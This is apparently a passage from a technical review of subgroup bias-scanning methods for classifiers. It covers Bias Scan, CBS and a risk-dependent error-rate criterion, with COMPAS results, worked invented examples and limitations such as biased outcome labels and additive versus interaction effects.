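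The weights make the comparison group resemble the protected class. Suppose 75 black and 25 other defendants are young men with a felony charge and no priors. Their propensity score is 0.75, which gives odds of 3, so each of the 25 gets a weight of 3 and together they count as 75 people.

The scan then searches the members of the protected class for the subgroup whose event variable departs most from these expected values. For three of the four scans the score is Bias Scan's F(S), with the event in place of the outcome and the expected value in place of the prediction. The separation scan of predictions needs a different score, because its event is a probability instead of a yes or no. For each person it takes the log-odds of the actual prediction minus the log-odds of the expected one, $\Delta_i$, and assumes that these differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.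 The alternative hypothesis shifts them all by the same amount in the subgroup. The best shift is their average, $\bar\Delta$, and for *n* people the score is

$$F(S) = \frac{n\,\bar\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Once the shift is fixed, this score is also a sum over people, so the fast search over one attribute at a time still works.

The expected values are the weak point of the method. Boxer and colleagues use logistic regression for both models and warn that the results are reliable only if both models fit well. The lender's regression from the section on greedy search is an example of a poor fit. Suppose that, among borrowers who repay, a lender wrongly flags 70% of self-employed new customers and 30% of everyone else, whether or not they belong to the protected class. If the four combinations of self-employment and new-customer status are equally common, a regression with one term per attribute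 gives an expected rate of only 21% for borrowers with neither attribute. The actual rate for members of the protected class with neither attribute is 30%, so they would appear to face a bias that does not exist.

The significance test offers some protection against this. CBS uses a permutation test, which works like Zhang and Neill's bootstrap but shuffles the protected-class labels instead of drawing new outcomes, so it does not assume that the classifier's predictions are right. A misfit like the lender's would raise the scores in the shuffled data too, so it would be less likely to be mistaken for bias. But those higher scores would also make real biases harder to detect.

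Shuffling also removes any connection between the protected class and the other attributes. In real data, some profiles may be common in the protected class but very rare outside it, so their expected values are estimated from a few heavily weighted people. The shuffled data contain fewer such profiles, so the test may understate how much these estimates vary by chance.

### Tests with planted biases

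Boxer and colleagues tested CBS on 100 partly synthetic data sets, which kept the attributes of the COMPAS defendants but used newly generated outcomes and predictions. In each data set they picked a random protected class, such as women, and a random subgroup of it defined by two other attributes. They then planted a bias in that subgroup by either raising its predicted log-odds or lowering its true log-odds and redrawing the outcomes. Several of the tests used a shift of 1, which raises a prediction from 50% to 73%. Like Ravishankar and colleagues, they measured accuracy by the overlap between the planted and detected subgroups.

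They compared the four scans with two other methods. GerryFair, software by Kearns and colleagues, uses linear regressions to find people whose error rate differs from the overall rate. Multiaccuracy Boost repeatedly looks for inaccurate predictions and corrects them. All four scans were more accurate than either method for both kinds of planted bias. Separation scans were best at finding raised predictions, and sufficiency scans at finding lowered true risks. Scans of predictions generally did better than scans of recommendations, which discard the difference between a 51% risk and a 95% risk.

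As the planted bias spread to the whole protected class, GerryFair came close to CBS when the predictions were too high, and Multiaccuracy Boost came close for both kinds of bias. Both methods did poorly when the bias affected only a small part of the class. One would expect this pattern if the advantage of CBS comes from finding intersections.

To make the comparison fair, Boxer and colleagues changed both methods to search for bias in one direction only, and they removed anyone outside the protected class from the results before measuring accuracy. But the test still suits CBS, much as Zhang and Neill's simulation suited Bias Scan, because the planted biases had the form that the scan searches for. GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost are also mainly meant to correct classifiers, so their developers may not have needed them to identify the exact group affected.

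In another experiment, Boxer and colleagues planted no bias. They raised both the true and the predicted risk of a subgroup by the same amount, so its predictions remained right. The separation scans still flagged the subgroup, but the sufficiency scan of predictions, GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost did not. A finding from a separation scan can therefore mean that a group has a higher risk, that the predictions for it are too high, or both.

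Sufficiency scans can miss a different kind of error when the predictions contain no information beyond the attributes in the scan. Suppose a model uses only age, sex, race and prior offences, and wrongly triples the odds for young black women with no priors. Everyone with that profile gets the same inflated prediction. The scan compares these women with other young women who have no priors, and if race makes no difference to the true risk, both groups reoffend at the same rate. Boxer and colleagues prove that sufficiency is not violated in such a case, however wrong the predictions are. Bias Scan would find this error easily, so an auditor who has all of a classifier's inputs should run it alongside CBS.

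### COMPAS: a gap for black men, and another for older men

For the COMPAS data, Boxer and colleagues ran each scan with every attribute value in turn as the protected class. They treated scores of 5 or more as high risk. These are some of the subgroups that the scans of recommendations returned:

| Protected class | Subgroup found | People | Rate in subgroup | Rate in counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
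| **False positive rate** | | | | |
| Black | Men | 1,168 | 44% | 19% |
| Under 25 | Felony charge | 403 | 55% | 29% |
| More than five priors | Everyone | 349 | 66% | 26% |
| **Reoffending rate among those rated high risk** | | | | |
| 25 or over | Men with up to five priors | 772 | 52% | 67% |
| No priors | Everyone | 553 | 46% | 67% |

The first row refines a known racial disparity. Among all defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 42% of black defendants and 20% of others as high risk, a gap of 22 points. The gap was 25 points among men, and the group sizes imply that it was very roughly 12 points among women. An audit by race alone would therefore have found most of the disparity.

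Differences in age, charge and prior offences explain only about six points of the 25-point gap for men. This is a rough estimate based on the score for black men, 100.9, which corresponds to an expected false positive rate of about 25% if that rate was the same for all of them. The sufficiency scans found no significant bias against black defendants, which agrees with earlier findings that a COMPAS score means nearly the same thing for both races.

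With older defendants as the protected class, the sufficiency scans found a subgroup of men aged 25 or over with up to five priors. Of these 2,867 men, 35% reoffended, compared with 59% of younger men with up to five priors, and the difference was significant even after accounting for COMPAS scores. Boxer and colleagues describe COMPAS as well calibrated between older and younger defendants overall, so a check by age alone could have missed this difference.

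The scans offer little support for Zhang and Neill's finding about women with misdemeanor charges. With women as the protected class, the sufficiency scan of predictions returned women under 25, of whom 38% reoffended, compared with 60% of men under 25. With defendants charged with misdemeanors as the protected class, it returned women, but with a score of only 3.5. COMPAS may well overestimate the risk of some women, but the two methods identify different groups of them.

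The extra reoffenders that Barenstein found in the COMPAS file make the reoffending rates in the lower part of the table too high. They don't change the false positive rates, which include only people who did not reoffend.

At least one result looks wrong. With women as the protected class, the scan for false positives returned 40 women with more than five prior offences. COMPAS had rated 80% of them high risk, compared with 65% of men with similar records. If the expected rate for these women had been close to 65%, the score would have been about 2, but the published score is 46.9. That would require an expected rate of about 12% for all 40 women, which is implausible for people with so many prior offences. Either the second model fitted them very badly or the published table contains a mistake.

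Running every scan on every attribute value also requires about 60 separate significance tests. At the 5% level, around three would give false alarms even if COMPAS had no bias. The score for black men is probably too high for this to matter, but a borderline result from such an audit deserves little weight.

In the journal version, Boxer and colleagues also scanned a model trained on German Credit, a widely used data set of 1,000 bank customers. They found statistically significant intersectional biases there, as they had with COMPAS.

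### Turning Bias Scan into a scan for error rates

An auditor can also search for unequal error rates with the original Bias Scan by changing its inputs. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, do this for false positives as follows:

1. Keep only the people who did not have the outcome.
2. In place of the outcome, enter 1 for everyone whom the classifier flagged and 0 for everyone else.
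3. In place of each prediction, enter the average false positive rate of all these people.
4. Scan for underestimation.

The scan now looks for a group with more false positives than expected from the average rate. If we keep only the people who did have the outcome, the scan looks for a group with a high true positive rate instead. A high rate in one group means the classifier misses a larger share of these people elsewhere.

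For example, in the figures above, COMPAS gave a high-risk rating to about 30% of all defendants who did not reoffend. At that rate, it would have rated 350 of the 1,168 black men in this group high risk, but it rated about 514 of them high risk. The best *q* for these men is 1.83, and their score is about 51. The 349 people with more than five priors score about 96, so the scan would rank them first.

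The relabelled scan compares each group with the average for everyone, whatever their record, whereas CBS compares black men with other men and allows for differences in age, charge and priors. The relabelled scan is simpler because it does not need a protected class or a model of what the class would have received. But it will mostly return groups with a high rate of reoffending, such as people with long criminal records, and few auditors would call it unfair that COMPAS flags them more often.

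### Are unequal error rates evidence of unfairness?

Some researchers reject error rates as a measure of discrimination. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) describes a hypothetical judge who can tell perfectly which defendants are risky and detains only those. The judge applies one standard to everyone and balances public safety against defendants' rights as well as anyone could. Error rates will still usually differ between two groups if their distributions of risk differ. To equalise the error rates, the judge would have to detain some low-risk defendants or release some high-risk ones.

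This is called the problem of inframarginality. Error rates depend on both the decision-maker's rule and how risk is distributed within each group, so a gap in error rates between groups cannot show that the rule is harsher for one of them. Groups A and B are an example, as is the planted shift that the separation scans flagged.

Grossman and colleagues also argue that error rates fit poorly with American law on disparate impact, which covers policies that harm a group without intent to discriminate. Courts generally ask whether a policy affects the group disproportionately, whether a legitimate goal justifies this, and whether an equally effective alternative would do less harm. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court rejected an employer's high school diploma requirement because it excluded many black workers and did not indicate better job performance. A rule that follows risk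 as closely as possible has a justification that the diploma requirement lacked.

One alternative they discuss is to compare people with the same estimated risk. They applied it to about 1.5 million stops by California police in 2022 and found that officers searched black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying contraband. Comparing people at the same risk can therefore still detect disparities, and if the risk estimates are right, differences in risk don't explain them.

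Menghani and colleagues accept that a difference in risk between groups can justify some gap in their error rates, but not a gap of any size. In their example, everyone in one group has a 51% risk of reoffending and everyone in the other has a 49% risk. The predictions are exactly right, and officials flag anyone above 50%. The first group then has a false positive rate of 100% and the second a rate of 0%. A comparison at equal risk would not show bias here, because the rule follows risk perfectly. Menghani and colleagues consider a two-point difference in risk far too small to justify this gap, but say that risks of 99% and 1% could justify it.

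The example is persuasive because a much more equal policy would catch almost as many reoffenders. Suppose each group has 100 people. Flagging everyone in the first group catches 51 future reoffenders. Flagging a random half of each group catches 50 on average and gives both groups a false positive rate of 50%. Because the random policy catches slightly fewer, it would not count as an equally good alternative under the legal test. It also treats people with the same risk differently. The objection is right that a gap in error rates does not prove that a classifier or its threshold is biased. The reply is about how large a gap society should accept from an unbiased classifier, which is a separate question.

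### A limit that depends on risk

Menghani and colleagues turn this view into a rule. For a subgroup S with a higher average risk than everyone else, they accept a gap in false positive rates if

$$\text{FPR}(S) - \text{FPR}(\text{others}) \;\le\; \lambda\,\bigl[\,p(S) - p(\text{others})\,\bigr]$$

Here *p* is the average true risk among people who did not have the outcome, and λ is a number that the user chooses. A larger gap counts as insufficiently justified disparate impact. In the 51% and 49% example, the gap is 100 points and the difference in risk is 2 points, so λ must be at least 50 to justify the gap. With risks of 99% and 1%, a λ of 1.02 is enough. When λ is zero, no gap is acceptable. When λ is very large, almost any difference in risk justifies almost any gap, which is close to comparing people at equal risk. If a subgroup's risk is lower than everyone else's, its false positive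 rate must be no higher than theirs.

The search for violations uses the relabelled scan with one input changed. Each person's expected rate becomes the average false positive rate plus λ times the amount by which that person's risk exceeds the average risk. Suppose the average false positive rate is 30% and the average risk is 40%. For someone with a risk of 50%, the expected rate is 30% when λ is 0, 40% when it is 1 and 60% when it is 3. With a λ of 10 it would be 130%, so the program caps it at 100%, then checks for and corrects any false finding the cap created.

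The true risks are usually unknown, so the auditor has to estimate them from the data with a separate model. In one experiment, Menghani and colleagues got nearly the same results with estimated risks as with the true ones. They warn that a poor model or too little data could still bias the scan.

### Does the scan find the right groups?

Their first experiment recreated the 51% and 49% example with the attributes of the COMPAS defendants. As the theory predicts, the scan found the disadvantaged group when λ was below 50 and found nothing when it was above. When they spread out the risks within each group by three percentage points either way, the cutoff fell to about 17, and with ten points it fell to about 5. Gaps this extreme therefore require groups in which nearly everyone's risk is close to the threshold, which is rare in practice.

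The second experiment tested whether the scan can find biased predictions. Menghani and colleagues estimated realistic risks from the COMPAS data, used those risks to generate outcomes, and raised the predictions for one random subgroup defined by age, sex and race. They repeated this 200 times for each combination of bias size and λ. When the bias was small, the scan found the right subgroup most reliably at intermediate values of λ. With λ at zero, groups with a naturally high risk scored higher than the subgroup with the planted bias. With a large λ, the difference in risk was enough to offset the planted bias too.

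Menghani and colleagues take this as evidence that their criterion works better than either extreme. The result shows that allowing for risk helps the scan separate biased predictions from ordinary differences between groups, but not that an intermediate λ is fairer. They counted only the planted bias as a correct answer and treated the natural gaps as distractions. Someone who believes all gaps in error rates are unfair would say the scan was right to return the groups with natural gaps when λ was zero.

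On the real COMPAS data, the results depend heavily on λ. With λ at 0 or 0.3, the first scan for false positives returned people with more than five priors. After Menghani and colleagues corrected the thresholds for that group, the second scan returned people under 25. With λ at 1, the second scan instead returned women under 25 who faced felony charges, had either no priors or more than five, and belonged to one of three racial categories. With λ at 3 or more, the scan found nothing.

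They present the bias against younger women as subtle and undetectable at either extreme. The evidence for it is thin. The subgroup scored 7.5, below the simple threshold log(*N*/0.05) of 12.4, where *N* is the 11,907 rectangular subgroups that the attributes form. Its definition is also odd because it leaves out women with one to five priors. A scan for true positives with λ at 1 returned white women under 25, which suggests a similar bias, but that subgroup scored only 4.4.

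### Correcting a gap, and choosing λ

An auditor who finds an unjustified gap can reduce it by changing the threshold for the affected group. In the COMPAS data, flagging everyone with a predicted risk of at least 45% gives false positive rates of 44.8% for black defendants and 22.0% for others. Menghani and colleagues show that raising the threshold to 50% for black defendants and lowering it to 40% for others brings the rates to 34.3% and 32.5%. But the new thresholds wrongly flag more of the other defendants, and they flag only 62.8% of the black defendants who go on to reoffend, down from 72.0%. Correcting one group can also create a gap for another, so Menghani and colleagues scan again after each correction.

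Drawing the threshold at random for each person would also soften a sharp cutoff. If the threshold varied evenly between 40% and 60%, the groups with risks of 51% and 49% would have false positive rates of 55% and 45% instead of 100% and 0%. Menghani and colleagues do not recommend adding this randomness, because people with the same risk would then be treated differently. They point out that courts already have some randomness, since defendants may get a harsh or lenient judge by chance.

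All of these decisions depend on λ. Menghani and colleagues derive it from three costs:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{cost of a false positive} + \text{cost of a false negative}}{\text{cost of a gap in error rates}}$$

To measure the last of these, they suggest asking a policy-maker to choose between two systems. Suppose the first wrongly flags 40% of the people who would not reoffend in one group and 20% in another group of the same size. The second has the same false positive rate in both groups. How high would that rate have to be before the policy-maker preferred the first system? If false positives and false negatives are equally costly, their formula converts the answers as follows:

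| Highest equal rate the policy-maker would accept | λ |
|---|---|
| 31% | 10 |
| 33% | 3 |
| 35% | 2 |
| 40% | 1 |
| 63% | 0.3 |

This makes the lower values of λ hard to defend. A policy-maker with a λ of 1 would accept a system that wrongly flags 40% of both groups in place of one that wrongly flags 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, which would double the errors in the second group without helping anyone in the first. With a λ of 0.3, the policy-maker would accept higher error rates for both groups to make them equal. Yet the scan found violations in the COMPAS data at these values and none at 3, which corresponds to a more moderate preference.

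Different costs would change the table, and people may reasonably disagree about which costs to use. Menghani and colleagues therefore suggest asking many groups for their preferences, especially those the classifier affects, or running the scan with a range of costs and letting readers judge the results.

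## What a perfect search would still miss or misdescribe

With enough restarts, or an exact search, an auditor could be sure of finding the rectangular subgroup with the highest score. Small groups would be no easier to test, and Bias Scan would still not test for unequal error rates. The highest-scoring subgroup can also describe the bias poorly or miss it entirely.

### Biases that form no rectangle

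Ravishankar and colleagues assume in their theorems that the bias affects a rectangular subgroup, because such groups are cohesive and easy to interpret. But a classifier's errors could affect only black men and white women, for example, who together don't form a rectangular subgroup.

Suppose a classifier predicts a 40% risk for everyone, and there are 500 people in each combination of sex and age. It is right about young men and old women, but only 25% of young women and old men have the outcome:

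| Group | People | Observed rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women and old men together (not rectangular) | 1,000 | 25% | 49.9 |
| Young women | 500 | 25% | 24.9 |
| Old men | 500 | 25% | 24.9 |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 32.5% | 24.0 |
| All women | 1,000 | 32.5% | 12.0 |

The scan cannot return young women and old men together. It returns one or the other, so the auditor finds only half of the problem. With a penalty of one point per attribute value, the scores for young women and old men both drop to 22.9, and the scan returns everyone instead. The auditor would then conclude that the classifier overestimates risk for everyone, although it is right for half of the people.

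Repeated scans help if the first one finds an affected group. The auditor can correct the predictions for young women, scan again and find old men, much as Zhang and Neill corrected and rescanned the COMPAS predictions. But if the first scan returns everyone, the correction lowers all predictions to 32.5%, which makes the previously correct predictions for young men and old women wrong. Later scans would then have to find all four combinations of age and sex to fix the predictions, and the audit would list four biased groups instead of two.

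An auditor who suspects such a pattern can merge sex and age into one attribute with four values, so that the scan can select "young woman" and "old man" together. This raises the number of subgroups only from 9 to 15, but a data set with ten attributes has 45 pairs that the auditor could merge.

The linear groups that Němeček and colleagues search do not solve the problem. Each includes everyone whose points for traits such as age and sex add up to at least a threshold, so it cannot include young women and old men while excluding both young men and old women. The scores of young women and old men have the same sum as the scores of young men and old women, so if the first two both reach the threshold, at least one of the others must too.

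*Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) describes a test that does not restrict a subgroup's shape. It estimates how wrong each person's prediction is likely to be, sorts people by that estimate, and looks for a point in the order where the relationship between estimated and actual errors changes. With good estimates, young women and old men would end up side by side. In the paper's experiments, this test far outperformed existing ones. But a stretch of a sorted list has no short definition, so the auditor needs further charts to work out which attributes matter.

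### Errors that cancel within a group

Because the score depends only on a subgroup's totals, overestimates and underestimates within the subgroup offset each other. Zhang and Neill found such a subgroup in their credit data. The model predicted that 61% of its accounts would become delinquent, and 61% did, but the model misclassified far more of them than expected.

The predicted risks determine how many mistakes to expect. Suppose a lender treats every account with a predicted risk above 50% as a future delinquency. If the predicted risks are accurate, the lender will be wrong about 10% of the accounts with a 90% risk and 32% of those with a 32% risk. Zhang and Neill's high-error variant looks for the subgroup in which mistakes most exceed the expected number.

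The ordinary score can do this with different inputs. In place of the outcome, the auditor enters 1 for each misclassified account and 0 for the others. In place of the prediction, the auditor enters the chance of a mistake, which is *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. A scan for underestimation then finds groups with too many mistakes. These invented figures have the same average as the credit group:

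| Predicted risk | Accounts | Predicted delinquencies | Actual delinquencies | Expected mistakes | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 61 | 10 | 39 |
| 32% | 100 | 32 | 61 | 32 | 61 |
| Both | 200 | 122 | 122 | 42 | 100 |

The predictions don't help tell these accounts apart, but their total is right, so the ordinary score is zero for both overestimation and underestimation. The score for mistakes is 45.3.

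An ordinary scan could also find the problem if predicted risk were one of its attributes, as the COMPAS score was for Zhang and Neill. It would give the accounts with a predicted risk of 90% a score of 29.4 for overestimation, and those at 32% a score of 17.7 for underestimation. The high-error scan has the advantage of reporting both sets of accounts as one group with one problem.

However, the high-error scan detects cancelling errors only when predictions are too extreme. The lender's regression in the section on greedy search was off by nine points for every borrower. The scan would miss this because the model made 1,200 mistakes among the 4,000 borrowers, fewer than the 1,382 its predictions imply.

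Debelak's FairTree tests separately whether the average error and the variability of errors change with an attribute. One of his examples is a program that grades essays by non-native speakers inconsistently, some accurately and others arbitrarily. In simulations where two groups differed only in the variability of their errors, FairTree's two versions correctly identified the difference 93% and 83% of the time.

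Those simulations used graded scores. Yes-or-no outcomes are harder to handle because their variance depends on the risk *p*. The variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 at a risk of 40% and 0.09 at 10%, so a higher-risk group here has more variable errors even if every predicted risk is correct. The high-error scan accounts for this by calculating the expected mistakes from each person's prediction.

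### Missing attributes and badly placed bands

A scan can describe groups only by the attributes in the data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* mentions discrimination against Hungarian Roma in the housing market. Suppose a tenant-screening model overestimates their risk of missing rent by 15 percentage points, but the data record only nationality, not ethnicity. If one in ten Hungarian applicants is Roma, the gap among all Hungarian applicants is 1.5 points. The group is ten times as large but the gap is a tenth as big, so the score falls to about a tenth.

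The same paper argues that a fairness measure should not improve just because someone drops data on group identity. The highest score from Bias Scan fails this requirement. When an attribute is added, the scan can still form every subgroup it could form before, by including all of the attribute's values. Deleting an attribute can therefore lower the highest score but never raise it, so a developer could make an audit look better by removing columns.

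The auditor can guard against this by publishing the list of attributes and explaining any omissions. The auditor can also collect a missing attribute for the audit sample alone, or scan a related attribute such as neighbourhood or language. The paper accepts that privacy can be a good reason not to collect more data, but making the result look better is not a good reason.

The scan can also miss a bias tied to a recorded attribute, because continuous attributes such as age must be divided into bands. Suppose there are 100 people at each age from 20 to 29, and a classifier predicts a 40% risk for all of them. The prediction is right except at ages 23 to 26, where 25% have the outcome. Those 400 people would score 19.9 as a subgroup. If the bands are 20–24 and 25–29, each contains two of the affected ages, and the observed rate is 34% in both. The best subgroup the scan can select is then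 everyone in their twenties, with a score of 7.6.

If age were recorded in single years, the scan could select 23 to 26 exactly. But ten ages have 1,023 possible sets, compared with 3 for two bands, which raises the simple threshold log(*N*/0.05) from 4.1 to 9.9. The scan also treats ages as unordered categories, so it might add 21 or 29 because of a few chance outcomes. Allowing only unbroken ranges of ages would reduce the number of sets to 55 and the threshold to 7.0. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and Neill listed better treatment of continuous variables as future work.

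Debelak simulated students aged 13 to 18 and a grading program whose errors shifted for those under 15. He compared FairTree, which uses exact ages, with SliceLine, an earlier program for finding groups with high errors, which needed the ages grouped into four bands. SliceLine detected a problem in 7% of the simulations, and one version of FairTree detected one in all of them. FairTree's other version also used exact ages but detected a problem in only 10%, so the bands cannot explain most of this difference.

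### When the recorded outcome is biased

Bias Scan treats the recorded outcome as the truth, but the COMPAS data record arrests, not offences. Chouldechova warns that fairness audits may be misleading if police catch offenders in some groups more often than in others.

Suppose 40% of people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods. Police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in the first and half in the second, so the rearrest rates are 30% and 20%. A model that predicts these rates passes the scan with a score of zero, although it rates the first neighbourhood as riskier only because police arrest a larger share of the reoffenders there.

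A model that predicts 25% for everyone correctly treats the neighbourhoods as equally risky, but the scan still flags it as biased. With 2,000 people in each neighbourhood, the model scores 12.8 for underestimating risk in the first and 14.0 for overestimating it in the second. An auditor who adjusted the predictions to remove these apparent errors would build the difference in policing into them.

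Ravishankar and colleagues prove that Bias Scan can detect a bias in the training data if the audit data are free of it, but this condition may not hold in practice. They cite marijuana possession, for which police arrested black people in much higher proportions despite similar rates of use. If the training and audit data both come from the same police records, the same inflated odds appear in the predictions and the outcomes, so the best *q* is 1 and the scan detects no bias.

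Larger samples would only give more precise measurements of the wrong outcome. Researchers have also identified this problem outside policing, including in child-maltreatment hotlines and health care, according to *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022).

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) concludes that COMPAS is not biased as a measure of rearrest but is biased as a measure of reoffending. The first conclusion fits the comparison by race, but not the predictive bias Zhang and Neill found by prior offences and among young men.

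A partial remedy is to use an outcome that depends less on police discretion, such as rearrest for violent crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites earlier research concluding that arrests for violent crimes could be an almost racially unbiased measure of offending, but does not assume this. Violent rearrests are also rarer than rearrests in general, which makes any bias harder to detect.

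One can also work out how biased the outcomes would have to be to overturn a finding. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell (2020) do this for racial bias in COMPAS and in a tool built on Pennsylvania sentencing data. They represent the amount of bias in the labels with one parameter and calculate how a model's fairness changes as that parameter varies.

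A simpler version of this reasoning applies to the scan's own findings. COMPAS predicted a rearrest rate of 50% for young men, and the observed rate was 60%. If police catch young men who reoffend 1.2 times as often as the predictions imply, that alone would explain the gap. For the women with misdemeanor charges, the predicted rate was 38% and the observed rate was 21%. To explain that gap, police would have to catch those who reoffend only 0.55 times as often as the predictions imply. Uneven policing could therefore more easily explain the first finding than the second, although the second has weaker statistical support.

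### Separate effects that look like an interaction

Separate errors for age, race and sex can also cause the scan to return a combination such as young black men. An auditor therefore can't conclude from that result alone that the classifier has a problem specific to people who are young, black and male.

Suppose there are 300 people in each of the eight combinations of two ages, two races and two sexes, and a classifier predicts a 40% risk for everyone. Being young, being black and being male each multiply the true odds by 1.35, and the opposite value of each attribute divides them by 1.35:

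| Group | People | Observed rate | Score for underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 1,200 | 47% | 13.8 |
| Young black people | 600 | 55% | 26.5 |
| Young black men | 300 | 62% | 29.8 |

Young black men have the highest score of all 27 rectangular subgroups. Their true odds are 2.46 times the predicted odds, which is 1.35 × 1.35 × 1.35, one factor for each condition. The combination has no effect beyond these three separate effects, so there is no interaction. An auditor would not discover this by dropping one condition at a time, as Zhang and Neill did with their COMPAS groups, because the score falls whichever condition is dropped.

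A better check is to correct the separate effects first. The auditor fits a logistic regression that starts from the classifier's log-odds and adds one term for each attribute value, then scans the corrected predictions. In this example, nothing remains to find. If a combination still had a significant score, the separate effects could not explain it. This second scan needs many random restarts because the regression leaves the errors that greedy search is most likely to miss.

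The distinction between separate effects and an interaction affects how to correct the error that a young black man faces, though not its size. Separate effects need a correction for each attribute, while an interaction needs one for the combination. The distinction also matters in law, because someone who faces separate biases by race and sex can bring a complaint about each, but a bias that exists only at their intersection may fit neither complaint. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who developed the theory of intersectionality, described the intersectional experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

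Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether common measures can tell the two apart. They simulated loan decisions for 10,000 people in each of five data sets. One had no bias, one had bias by a single attribute, one had separate biases by sex and race, one had only an interaction, and one had both separate biases and an interaction. They tested the unfairness measure of Kearns and colleagues, among others, but not Bias Scan.

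The measures were higher with the two separate biases than with the interaction alone, and highest when the separate biases and the interaction were both present. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the measures are more sensitive to additive discrimination. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because it depends on how strong they made each bias, and there is no obvious way to make an interaction as strong as two separate effects. They also drew each data set only once.

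A second result is more convincing. Strengthening either kind of bias on its own steadily raised all four measures of the loan decisions, so a high value cannot show which kind is present. The example of the young black men shows that Bias Scan's score has the same limitation.

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, examined how often this confusion affects audits of language models. They created 10,000 fictional Indian people with six attributes, including caste, religion and gender identity. Language models rated each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression. For each of 738 pairs of attribute values, such as "transgender" and "queer", the researchers asked whether the model's ratings for the combination differed from what the two values would predict separately.

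Many audits call a combination intersectional if its average response is further from a reference point than the average for either value alone. Separate effects can easily meet this criterion just by adding up. Suppose a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. By Pythagoras' theorem, a Muslim woman is then five points from the reference, further than either group.

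Rahul and colleagues instead fitted a regression with one term for each attribute value and measured how far each combination was from its prediction. To find out what chance could produce, they randomly reversed the signs of the regression's errors, which preserves the separate effects but removes any interaction. The two methods gave these results:

| | Usual criterion | Test against the additive model |
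|---|---|---|
| Pairs flagged, average of 13 open models | 7.1% (52) | 3.0% (22) |
| Pairs flagged per simulated data set with no interactions | 66.1 | 0.09 |

Only about nine pairs per model appear in both sets of flags. The usual criterion missed most of the interactions that the additive test found and flagged many pairs that the test did not. It also flagged more pairs in simulated data without interactions than in the real models, so its 7.1% is little evidence of interactions.

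The 3.0% is uncertain too. Only about half of all the flagged pairs reappeared in a new sample of fictional people. The most robust finding was an interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation, which the researchers confirmed in all 13 open models by changing only those two labels in otherwise identical descriptions. In 12 models, the same method found an interaction between caste and class that the main test had missed because the relevant groups were too small.

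Rahul and colleagues cite Zhang and Neill as earlier work on searching for subgroups, but they did not test Bias Scan. They also did not measure predictive bias, because they had no true outcomes to compare with the models' ratings. Their results support using an additive model as the baseline before calling a bias intersectional, but they don't show how often Bias Scan's findings are only additive.

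Even with that baseline, the answer depends on the scale. When Rahul and colleagues analysed the individual questionnaire items instead of combining them into nine scores, the share of flagged pairs rose from 3.0% to 7.5%. The same issue arises with risks. Suppose the risk is 5% for people with neither of two attributes, and each attribute doubles the odds. The risk is then 9.5% with one attribute and 17.4% with both. There is no interaction in odds, but there is one in percentage points, because adding the two 4.5-point increases to 5% gives only 14%. An auditor who reports an interaction from Bias Scan should therefore state that it is an interaction in odds.
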